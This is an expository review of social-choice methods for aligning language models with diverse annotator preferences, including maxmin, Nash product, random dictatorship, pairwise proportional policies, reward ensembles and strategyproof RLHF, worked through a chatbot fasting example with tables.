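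Adding a third policy, which gives the users scores of 6 and 3, separates them. The Gini weights here are 0.65 for the lower score and 0.35 for the higher.

| Scores | Average | Generalised Gini | Nash product (geometric mean) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | **5** | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 3 | 4.5 | **4.05** | **4.24** | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

Three of the four belong to the family of power means,

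((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the average, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting p fall towards minus infinity gives the minimum. A smaller p therefore gives more weight to the lowest scores. The Gini function can also give the average, by weighting all scores equally, or the minimum, by putting all the weight on the lowest score.

Considering only the worst-off group can mean missing improvements for other groups that would harm no one. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) warn in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the minimum often leads to inefficient solutions. In the fasting case, an even lottery over A, B and C gives every group an average score of 1. Always producing B would raise group 2's score to 2 and still leave no group below 1. Because the two policies have the same minimum, the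 KL penalty favours the lottery if the reference model already produces the three responses equally often. Maxmin training would then leave the model unchanged, however small τ is, and the chatbot would keep refusing one request in three.

Breaking ties in favour of the next-lowest group would fix this when there is no KL penalty. The generalised Gini function is a more robust fix. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, it gives always producing B a value of 1.17 and the lottery a value of 1, so the policy moves towards B if the penalty is weak enough.

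Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, look for a middle course by adjusting the groups' weights during training. Their method keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards, made up of 80% of the old value and 20% of the latest. A group's weight is proportional to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1).

If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, the first gets a weight of 27% and the second gets 73%. The method combines the weighted rewards through a smooth formula, so every group keeps some influence. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, it switches to a plain average. Each group scores the model's responses itself and sends back only the rewards, which keeps its preference data private.

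The researchers trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to match how different countries, or different groups of Americans, answer survey questions. Adaptive weights raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most tests, they also produced higher average and worst-group scores than training directly to raise the lowest group's score. Direct training should do at least as well on that lowest score, so its shortfall probably reflects a training problem. Each update that follows one group discards what the model could have learned from the other groups' rewards.

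Training on the minimum sometimes scored higher than adaptive weights. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers for American groups, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group a slightly higher score (0.294 against 0.285) but a considerably lower average (0.434 against 0.499). With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the minimum had the higher average in one test (0.823 against 0.780). All these scores measure agreement with another model's predictions of each group's survey answers, not how satisfied real people would be with a chatbot's replies.

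### Regret instead of reward

Some groups may score low whatever the policy does. If a group can score no more than 0.3 from any response, maxmin will keep favouring it even when its score is already close to that limit.

Chidambaram and colleagues therefore minimise the largest *regret*. A group's regret is its average reward under a policy trained for it alone, minus its average reward under the shared policy. If the lowest possible score for the group that can reach only 0.3 is 0, its regret is at most 0.3, and other groups will usually have larger regrets.

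Their method first learns hidden annotator types. It computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, whereas the sorting described above assigns each annotator to just one. If the two types were equally common, the member of group 2 whose answers had joint probabilities of 0.73 and 0.08 would count as 90% group 2 and 10% group 3. The method then trains one policy per type with DPO.

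To combine these policies into one, the method starts with equal weights on the types and trains a shared policy on everyone's comparisons. Each annotator's comparisons count according to the weights of the types that person probably belongs to. The method then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of types with high regret exponentially, and trains again. This approximates the full problem using less memory, since solving the full problem would require all the policies in memory at once. The guarantee of an efficient solution applies to a more restricted version that only combines the type policies.

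In the fasting case every group's best possible score is 2, so its regret is 2 minus its score, and minimising the largest regret again selects B.

### Comparing one group's satisfaction with another's

So far a first choice has been worth 2 to every group. Suppose the reward model for group 1 uses a scale twice as large, so that A scores 4, B scores 2 and C scores 0. Every group's ranking stays the same, but a lottery that picks B two thirds of the time and C one third now gives groups 1, 2 and 3 average scores of 4/3, 5/3 and 4/3. This raises the lowest average from 1 to 4/3, the highest minimum any policy can reach.

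Group 1 now gets its last choice a third of the time, and its average on the old scale has fallen from 1 to 2/3. It fares worse only because its larger scale made it look well served. Halving its scale instead would have the opposite effect, and the maxmin policy would produce A a third of the time.

Such differences in scale can easily arise. If members of group 1 choose the higher-ranked of two neighbouring responses 88% of the time and members of the other groups do so 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives group 1 a reward gap of 2 and the others a gap of 1. Group 1's gap may be larger only because its members agree more with each other or click more carefully.

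The zero point is arbitrary too, since adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume a form for the reward that makes comparisons between groups well defined. The assumption fixes a zero for the calculation, but doesn't establish that two groups with equal rewards are equally satisfied.

The next table shows how four rules respond when group 1's scores are doubled or reduced by 1. There is no KL penalty, ties go to the policy that is better for the next-lowest group, and the Nash product requires every group's score to be above zero.

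| Rule | Original scores | Group 1 doubled | Group 1 reduced by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, by population share | B | A | B |
| Maxmin | B | 2/3 B, 1/3 C | 1/2 A, 1/2 B |
| Smallest maximum regret | B | 1/3 A, 2/3 B | B |
| Nash product, groups equal | B | B | 1/3 A, 2/3 B |

Using regret solves the zero-point problem, because a constant added to a group's scores cancels when one average is subtracted from another. Scale still matters, but doubling group 1's scores now doubles its regret, so the policy moves towards group 1 instead of away from it. With the Nash product, as Fan and colleagues note, multiplying one user's rewards by a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but the product still needs a meaningful zero.

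Annotators who understood the rule would have reason to misreport their preferences, and how they would do so depends on the rule. A group benefits from exaggerating its preferences under the average or regret rule, and from seeming hard to please under maxmin.

Comparing losses instead of rewards doesn't avoid the difficulty. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that Brodkey and colleagues describe, gives the policy each user's group label and minimises the largest loss of any group. Losses share a unit, but they measure how predictable a group's choices are rather than how well the policy serves the group. If a group splits evenly on every pair, no policy can bring its loss below 0.693 per comparison, so training could concentrate on that group without being able to help it.

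The developer must also decide whether a lottery counts as fair. In the doubled case, the lottery over B and C has the highest minimum if the developer averages each group's score over many answers. But group 1 gets 0 whenever the chatbot produces C. If the developer instead takes the lowest score for each answer and then averages, the lottery scores 2/3 and always producing B scores 1.

Siddique and colleagues take the first view and show that lotteries can make policies fairer. Fan and colleagues take the second, to avoid calling a policy fair when it treats someone badly in every episode. The second view suits a question about fasting, which a user may ask only once. But the best policy under this view can be much harder to compute. Fan and colleagues proved that, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best expected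 Nash product when an episode involves a series of decisions.

### How much a tiny group can take

Maxmin ignores the size of a group. One advantage over giving each group equal weight in the data is that splitting group 1 into three identical age bands changes nothing. But ignoring size also lets a very small group redirect the policy.

Suppose 1% of the population wants a fourth response, D, which lectures the user about the morality of fasting. These people score D at 2 and the other responses at 0, and everyone else scores D at 0. The maxmin policy now produces B two thirds of the time and D one third. The lowest average among the original three groups falls from 1 to 2/3, and the population average falls from 1.24 to 0.83. The policy would be the same if the new group made up 0.01% of the population.

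Whether this is acceptable depends on what the group stands to lose. If the 1% were people with eating disorders for whom response A is dangerous, many would accept much worse responses for everyone else to protect them. That justification doesn't apply if the 1% simply enjoy a lecture. The scores don't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge which groups and complaints deserve protection. Setting a minimum group size is simpler, but it could exclude the vulnerable people a developer would choose maxmin to protect.

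Another option is to give larger groups more weight without making the policy depend on size alone. If each group's score in a Nash product is raised to the power of its population share, the best policy produces D 1% of the time.

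## Represent views in proportion to their support

The Nash product, with population shares as exponents, gave the 1% who wanted response D exactly 1% of the answers. Random dictatorship draws an annotator at random and produces that person's first choice, so every view gets answers in proportion to the share of annotators who rank it first.

Annotators have no reason to lie under this rule, because a person's answer matters only if the draw picks that person, and a false answer would then replace their favourite with something they like less. Kim and colleagues also show that moving a response up someone's ranking never makes it less likely to be chosen, whereas under Nash learning it can. Adding paraphrases of a response doesn't reduce other responses' share, because the paraphrases only divide the first choices that the original would have won.

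Such a policy is simple to train if the developer has asked each annotator for a favourite. A model trained to imitate those favourites minimises its log loss by matching its probabilities to their frequencies, so ordinary imitation training leads to random dictatorship without a reward model.

A developer who has learned each annotator's preferences separately doesn't need to keep one model per person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A model then affects people's welfare only through the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver. The achievable averages form a convex set, so a single model can match the averages of a lottery over everyone's ideal models, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The averages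 match only over all questions together, so the single model may favour one side more than the lottery would on any one question.

### Estimate support from the worst comparison

Most preference data contains only comparisons, which don't reveal first choices, as Kim and colleagues' two invented populations showed. The fasting case has the same problem, because a quite different population produces the same pooled preferences:

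| Population | Rankings | First choices for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% A > B > C, 25% B > C > A, 20% C > B > A | 55%, 25%, 20% |
| Alternative | 35% A > B > C, 20% A > C > B, 45% B > C > A | 55%, 45%, 0% |

A developer who has only the pooled preferences can't tell whether a fifth of the population wants the chatbot to refuse or nobody does.

The pooled preferences do set an upper limit on each response's support. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each alternative, so its share of first choices can't exceed its result in any comparison. Kim and colleagues therefore define

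u(y) = the lowest pooled preference for y over any other response,

and produce each response with probability

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the fasting case, A's worst result is 55%, B's is 45% (against A) and C's is 20% (against B). Dividing each by their total, 120%, gives a policy that produces A 45.8% of the time, B 37.5% and C 16.7%.

No response's share w(y) is larger than its limit u(y), so the ratio π(y) / w(y) is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits. Here the limits sum to 1.2, so α = 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, and every view gets at least 83% of its proportional share. The developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons alone. No other policy could guarantee more from the same table, because B's share could be 45% in one population and C's could be 20% in another, with A's at 55% in both.

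With only two responses, u is each side's share of support and the policy is exactly proportional. With more responses, the guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of M responses. Any policy gives at least one response a probability of 1/M or less, yet half the population might rank that response first and the other half last. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, which is 0.2 for ten responses.

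The paper's method always reaches this ceiling. For any two responses, the limits add up to at most 1, because each response's limit is no larger than its result against the other. Summing over all pairs shows that the limits for all M responses add up to at most M/2. Most populations allow better guarantees than the worst case. In simulated rankings of 20 responses with a lot of disagreement, the average guarantee was 0.34, compared with a worst-case ceiling of 0.10.

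Because the method is cautious, it overestimates the support for some responses. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, 30% of people rank X > Y > Z, 10% rank Y > Z > X, 30% rank Z > X > Y and 30% rank Z > Y > X. Three times as many people rank X first as rank Y first, and a majority prefers X to Y. But X loses to Z by 70% to 30%, so the policy produces Y 31% of the time and X only 23%.

Paraphrases are a bigger practical problem for this method, though they don't affect random dictatorship. If the model generates five versions of A and annotators are indifferent between them, each version's worst result is a 50% tie with another version. The five versions together get 79% of the probability, up from 46% for A alone, and the guarantee drops to 0.32. A developer who uses this method has to merge near-duplicates first.

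### Give the majority's choice more weight

A proportional policy can't also produce the Condorcet winner every time, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter β that moves between the two aims:

π(y) proportional to u(y) · e^(β · u(y)).

At β = 0 this is the original policy. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest u. A Condorcet winner always has the highest u, since its worst result is above 50% and every other response loses to it.

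The last row of the next table shows a simpler compromise for the fasting case. It sets a floor of half of u for each response and gives the remaining probability to A.

| Policy | A | B | C | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 46% | 38% | 17% | 0.83 |
| β = 1 | 50% | 37% | 13% | 0.64 |
| β = 5 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.20 |
| β = 10 | 76% | 23% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Floors of u/2, rest to A | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.50 |

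Raising β reduces the least popular view's share the most. With the floors, the policy produces A slightly more often than with β = 5, and group 3 still keeps half of its share instead of a fifth. But the floors also make the policy change abruptly when two responses are nearly tied and their order switches. If a few people changed their minds and B overtook A, 40% of the probability would move at once, whereas with β the probabilities change gradually.

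Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting. A group with share w can raise its favourite's probability to at most u / (u + 1 − w), which is never more than halfway from w to 1. Suppose group 3 falsely reports C > A > B in the fasting case. B's worst result falls from 45% to 25%, and C's probability rises from 16.7% to 20%, which is exactly the limit. But the probability of A, which group 3 likes least, rises to 55%. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, group 3's average score falls from 0.71 to 0.65. The limit applies only to the favourite's probability, which can rise even when misreporting leaves the group worse off.

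### Experiments with films and language models

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public dataset. They drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons, computed each policy and measured how often people preferred its choice to a random film. They repeated this 50 times.

At β = 0, the policy won 60% of these comparisons with an α of 0.49. As β increased, the win rate rose to 78% and α fell to 0. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77%, both with an α of 0. The average u was 0.19, which guarantees an α of only about 0.26, so the true first choices gave the policy a higher α than the worst case would have. A policy that picks films at random wins 50%, so proportionality reduced the lead over random choice from 28 percentage points to 10.

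Misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under Nash learning and 0.09 points under the new method with β = 1.

Kim and colleagues train a selector to find the alternatives most likely to beat a given response, because a language model can't list all its possible responses and look up the worst comparison for each. They use the selector to estimate u, then train the policy to match the resulting probabilities. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has three billion parameters. In the first test, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of simulated annotators wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted the opposite. One of these tests contrasted simple and expert answers, and the other contrasted friendly and unfriendly ones. The win rates compare each trained model with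 the original.

| Test | Measure | β = 0 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colours | α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise | α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Style | α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The colour test shows the expected trade-off. The expertise results are too close together to show anything, and the researchers attribute this to noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to classify the answers. For the colours, they could read the probabilities directly from the model.

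The values at β = 0 are also well below the theoretical ones. An exact policy would have an α of at least 0.2 with ten colours and exactly 1 with two kinds of answer. The trained model reached 0.09, 0.14 and 0.50 in the three tests. Classification errors may explain part of the gap in the last two, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point in all three. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence, which seems right, because the method changes a language model in the intended direction but the trained model doesn't yet meet the theoretical guarantee.

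### Why training on one reward narrows the output

Ordinary training does so badly on α because, without a KL penalty, it favours whichever response has the highest reward, however small its lead. Even equally good responses can disappear. Suppose two responses have the same high reward, a third has a low one, and the model initially produces the first more often than the second. Training then samples the first more often, so it gets more of the updates that raise good responses, and its lead over the second grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this feedback explains why the range of outputs narrows even under careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of being sampled more often.

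The usual remedy for lost diversity is the KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, diversity kept falling without the penalty, while adding it preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. Narrow output also has causes other than the reward. *PRISM* (2026) cites recent analyses that trace much of the loss to the data used after pretraining and the weights learned from it.

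Varied output doesn't necessarily represent people, either. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for example, trains models to give responses that are good, varied and not redundant. A chatbot could meet that standard by giving response A in ten different ways.

A KL penalty can also distort the proportions, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model rather than to people's preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response y to its only alternative, but the reference model produces y only 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the trained policy produces y 14% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses this bias and calls its extreme form *preference collapse*. If the developer replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, each response's probability becomes proportional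 to e^(r(y)). The policy then produces y 60% of the time, a result called *preference matching*.

Preference matching works as intended if the Bradley-Terry model fits. In the fasting case it doesn't, and matching the fitted rewards gives B 45% of the probability, although only 25% of people rank it first. Xiao and colleagues therefore distinguish matching the pooled preferences from *group preference matching*, where the policy reproduces each group's distribution of preferences in proportion to the group's size. If each group's distribution puts all its probability on the group's favourite, the policy's probabilities return to 55%, 25% and 20%.

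Xiao and colleagues report that RLHF can preserve overall preference ratios but fails the group version of this requirement. They mainly discuss the reward model, so the policy can still lose the ratios later if τ is small. They prove that the target for groups exists and is unique but, as Kim and colleagues point out, give no algorithm for reaching it.

### Train several reward models

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward models instead of extracting shares from one table. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight and requires the collection to be *pairwise calibrated*. This means that for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher must equal the fraction of annotators who prefer it. The developer then trains a separate policy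 on each reward model.

In the fasting case, three reward models are perfectly calibrated if each ranks the responses as one of the three groups does and their weights are 55%, 25% and 20%. The method requires no annotator identifiers, but it requires several labels per pair to measure what share of people prefer each response.

A small collection of reward models is enough for approximate calibration. If a developer picked k annotators at random and gave each one's reward model equal weight, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the typical error is therefore no more than 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones don't reproduce.

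Their collections had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model. That is easy to achieve, because they count a single reward model as predicting 100% or 0% for every pair. Counted this way, its average squared error in the fasting case can't be below 0.148, while the win probabilities from one Bradley-Terry model have an error of 0.01. The comparison still makes sense for a policy trained without restraint, which follows only the order of the rewards.

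Calibration doesn't guarantee proportional first choices. The alternative population in this section's first table gives a second perfectly calibrated collection, in which no reward model ranks C first. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any calibrated collection instead of the true one. A developer who wants proportional first choices has to require them separately.

The resulting policies can provide any of the three kinds of pluralism. For distributional pluralism, the system picks one policy at random for each request, in proportion to the weights. For steerable pluralism, users choose the policy. For Overton pluralism, the system shows the answers from all the policies side by side, so that each user sees the disagreement. This suits a question about a contested moral issue, but it doesn't work for the fasting question, because a user shown both a refusal and a direct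 answer still gets the direct answer.

A system can also put a varied set of answers to a vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a language model writes a diverse set of candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and the system returns only the winner. The jury's votes can be inspected, but a minority on the jury can still lose every time.

### Take turns across many prompts

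A policy can give each view its share without a lottery if developers consider many decisions together. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, imagine a developer who selects one response per prompt as a target for further training. Half the annotators always rank the most concise response first, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular response each time gives the first group its top choice on every prompt. Over 60 prompts, a proportional sequence would give the three groups their top choices on 30, 20 and 10 prompts respectively.

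A rule adapted from approval voting allows for the fact that real groups don't agree on everything. If a quarter of the annotators agree on an acceptable response for each of twelve prompts, at least one of them must accept the selected response on at least three. Applying the rule to rankings also requires a cutoff for how far down a list responses still count as acceptable.

If the same cutoff applies to every annotator and prompt, a suitable sequence always exists, but finding it may require seeing all the rankings in advance. A developer who finishes collecting data before training can realistically do this. If each annotator can have a different cutoff on each prompt, no rule can always meet the requirement, but letting annotators take turns choosing comes as close as any rule can.

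Such a sequence treats every decision as equally important, so Group 3 could get its way on ten questions about recipes and lose every question about health.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show that even one fixed linear reward can be proportional, in the sense that its ranking agrees with each group on at least as large a fraction of pairs as the group's share of the population. Averaging the groups' feature weights can fail this test completely. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want the opposite, the average favors direct answers, and the minority disagrees with every comparison.

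Their solution is the *angular mean*, the direction that minimizes the average squared angle to each person's weights. In this example it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If responses are spread evenly in every direction, agreement falls linearly with the angle, so the majority agrees with 60% of the ranking's comparisons and the minority with 40%.

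The example also shows that this kind of proportionality can mean little. To lie between two opposite directions, the reward has to use a feature that neither group cares about. If that feature is length, the angular mean gives it a weight of 0.95 and gives directness only 0.31. The chatbot then ranks responses mainly by length, and the minority agrees with its rankings less than half the time.

On three real datasets, people's weights were similar enough that every method the researchers tried was proportional. When they selected more divided subsets, the angular mean did considerably better than the ordinary average, and a voting rule that could adjust from one batch of decisions to the next did better still.

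### When a proportional share is hard to defend

Random dictatorship may pick an answer that most people reject. The loss is modest in the fasting case, where a policy that always produces B beats random dictatorship in 53% of comparisons, but it can be far larger. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite response that is worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, while one compromise is worth 0.9 to everybody. Random dictatorship never produces the compromise, and its answers are worth 0.01 on average.

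*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that this loss can grow in proportion to the number of responses, even when people choose with some randomness. Nash learning's worst-case loss doesn't grow this way. Language models can generate many responses, so a developer should apply proportionality to a short list of substantially different answers.

Lowering α also helps. With α = 0.5 and the other half of the probability given to B, the chatbot produces A 27.5% of the time, B 62.5% and C 10%. Each group keeps half its share, and most answers are B, which nobody ranks last.

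The example of the 100 people also shows that counting only first choices can miss a compromise that many people find acceptable. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work. Hazon and colleagues' cutoffs are one way to count such a compromise, although their results show that greater flexibility makes the guarantees harder to meet.

Some views shouldn't be represented at all. If 1% of annotators think the best reply to a question about bombs is instructions for making one, a strictly proportional chatbot gives those instructions to one user in a hundred. If 10% of annotators have a date wrong, the chatbot gets it wrong one time in ten. Proportionality makes sense only when annotators represent a population that legitimately disagrees, and even then some answers may be too harmful to include.

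Halpern and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They score each reward model by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that a developer can remove extreme outliers from a calibrated collection with limited loss of calibration. The theorem covers only reward models that disagree more than twice as often as the best achievable one. In the fasting case, a reward model with group 3's ranking disagrees with a random annotator on 63% of pairs, compared with 37% for the best one, so it isn't an outlier.

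The score measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is. Filtering by it could remove the annotator who recognises a danger to people with eating disorders, and keep a harmful view that many people share. A developer who wants to exclude an answer for safety or accuracy reasons should take it off the list before computing anyone's share, and say why.

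## Compare the procedures on one case and audit the choice

Given the same population, the procedures in the last four sections produce four different policies for the fasting question. In the next table, "majority contests" covers majority labels and Nash learning. "Random annotator" is random dictatorship, and "pairwise proportional" is Kim and colleagues' method, which estimates support from each response's worst comparison. All the results assume accurate data and no KL penalty.

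| Procedure | Result | Data needed | Goal served | Goal given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | B | Comparisons from anyone | A coherent ranking that favours broadly acceptable answers | Majority preference, diversity |
| Majority contests | A | Several labels per pair, or a preference model | Agreement with majorities | Minority views |
| Maxmin | B | Comparisons linked to annotators, and a common scale for groups' scores | Protection of the worst-served group | Influence in proportion to size |
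| Random annotator | A 55%, B 25%, C 20% | Each annotator's favourite | Diversity, in exact shares | A consistent answer, compromises |
| Pairwise proportional | A 45.8%, B 37.5%, C 16.7% | Accurate pooled preferences, with duplicates merged | Diversity, in approximate shares | A consistent answer, exact shares |

The single reward and maxmin both choose B, but only the single reward's choice depends on C. If the chatbot never produced C, the single reward would favour A, while maxmin, with the same scores, would still choose B.

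### A small shift in opinion

Suppose 6% of the population moves from group 1 to group 2, perhaps after reading about the risks of fasting. The groups then make up 49%, 31% and 20%. If the same number of people move the other way instead, the shares are 61%, 19% and 20%.

| Procedure | 49/31/20 | 55/25/20 (original) | 61/19/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | B | B | A |
| Majority contests | B | A | A |
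| Maxmin | B | B | B |
| Random annotator | 49%, 31%, 20% | 55%, 25%, 20% | 61%, 19%, 20% |
| Pairwise proportional | 40.8%, 42.5%, 16.7% | 45.8%, 37.5%, 16.7% | 50.8%, 32.5%, 16.7% |

The first shift changes only the majority winner, and the second changes only the Borda winner. Neither rule is more stable in general, and under each, a shift of at most six points from the original shares is enough to change the winner. The two proportional policies change by only five or six points. Group sizes don't affect maxmin, but its result can change abruptly when a new group appears, as it did when 1% of the population wanted a lecture.

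Random sampling can push the result past a tipping point even if nobody changes their mind. If a developer draws 100 annotators at random from the original population, a majority of them will prefer B to A about 13% of the time.

A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often and τ = 0.1, the first shift changes Nash learning's output from 51% A and 40% B to 38% A and 54% B.

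### The same lie under five procedures

In the earlier misreporting example, group 1 members who make up 30% of the population made A the Borda winner by falsely ranking B last. The next table shows the result of the same lie under every procedure. The last column gives group 1's average score by its true preferences, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second.

| Procedure | Honest result | Result with false reports | Group 1's score |
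|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | B | A | 1 → 2 |
| Majority contests | A | A | 2 → 2 |
| Maxmin | B | One third each | 1 → 1 |
| Random annotator | 55%, 25%, 20% | 55%, 25%, 20% | 1.35 → 1.35 |
| Pairwise proportional | 45.8%, 37.5%, 16.7% | 37.9%, 31.0%, 31.0% | 1.29 → 1.07 |

The lie helps the liars only under the single reward. Under the pairwise proportional method it backfires, because it raises C's worst result from 20% to 45%, which shifts probability from A to C. Under maxmin, the liars look like a fourth group. A now appears a third of the time, but so does C, and the two effects cancel out for group 1.

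Majority contests are safe from manipulation here because 55% of people rank A first, so nobody else can stop A from winning by misreporting their preferences. But in the example with 23 voters, someone could raise Y's probability under Nash learning by ranking Y lower.

### Strategyproof reward learning

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether reward learning can have this property and what would have to be given up to get it. In their model, each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A strategic annotator answers every comparison as if those weights were different.

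They first showed that existing methods fail, including maxmin training and a method that maximises average reward. Their example for the average-reward method has two annotators, two features and two responses, here called P and Q. P scores 1/2 on each feature, while Q scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator, Ann, cares only about the first feature, and the other, Ben, only about the second.

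If both are honest, P is worth 1/2 to each of them and Q is worth 3/4 to Ann alone, so P wins by 1 to 3/4. But if Ann answers as though she also disliked the second feature, P seems worthless to her. The reported totals become 1/2 for P and 3/4 for Q, so Q wins. Ann gains 1/4 and Ben loses 1/2. In the worst case, a single liar in a larger group can reduce the average reward almost to nothing by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

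With k annotators, a strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average reward, however much data it has. The proof treats the method as a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either lets one annotator decide every outcome or always chooses between the same two responses. That annotator may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two responses may be worthless to everybody.

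The abstract describes this as performing k times worse than the best policy, but the theorem concerns the worst case. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, and its results vary widely from case to case. If no reward is negative, it always achieves at least 1/k of the best average score, because each annotator gets their favourite at least one time in k. It achieves barely more than that minimum in the earlier example with 100 people and a compromise that everyone likes, but 84% of the best average score in the fasting case.

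Kleine Buening and colleagues then accept a small incentive to lie in return for a better policy. Their method uses medians, which resist exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate why with three annotators who honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by answering 0, but the median stays at 6. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's comparisons.
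2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the data allow.

With k annotators, n comparisons per annotator and d features, the most an annotator can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n) and also depends on how well that person's comparisons cover the range of possible policies. The policy's shortfall from the best average reward has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each one must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

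The guarantees depend on a policy being able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative, so a majority vote between two options decides each feature's level. This assumption rarely fits language because features can conflict. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both as brief and as detailed as possible.

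The method also approaches the best average only if the median weight approaches the average weight as the pool grows. If 55% of people give directness a weight of 1 and 45% give it −3, the median is 1 but the average is −0.8, so using the median rewards direct answers when using the average would penalise them, however many people the developer asks.

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave out estimation error and ask which strategyproof procedures exist once annotators have reported their weights. They show that such a procedure in effect offers each person a menu of model behaviours and delivers that person's favourite. Everyone else's reports fix the menu, so lying can't enlarge it. Random dictatorship works this way, and so does a procedure that holds a separate vote on each choice between two responses. Exaggeration doesn't affect these votes because only the direction of each preference counts.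 The voting procedure again relies on having two options at a time, the case in which May's theorem made majority rule attractive.

### Who could manipulate a real model

An annotator can gain from a false report only if they care about the finished model, know roughly how the developer combines answers and can guess what other people will say. A contractor who gets randomly selected prompts and a fixed payment per comparison rarely meets all these conditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists inattention, ideology and the developer's own contracting as further reasons labels may mislead. Among contractors, inattention is probably a bigger problem than deliberate misreporting.

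Small pools are still easy to influence. In the fasting case, the Borda winner changes when just over 15% of annotators lie. In a pool of 40, about the number who labelled data for InstructGPT, that means seven people.

The risk is greater when developers learn from their users. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product, or a campaign with a view on abortion, has a motive to steer the result and can recruit helpers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that red-teamers, who test models by trying to provoke bad behaviour, may also want to steer it. One person may also open many accounts, so giving each account equal weight may give some people more weight than others. Conitzer and colleagues list resistance to this tactic among the properties that matter for voting over the internet.

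*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on incentives typically assumes that annotators are contracted professionals. It proposes filtering and weighting comparisons from unvetted users, using differences in performance between models as a signal of quality. Such a filter should catch people who click at random, but someone who lies only on one contested topic could pass it.

Developers could also pay annotators to answer honestly. The economics survey describes output-agreement schemes, which pay annotators when their answers match, and the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Output agreement suits factual questions but not contested ones, because it pays members of a minority to report the majority's view. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

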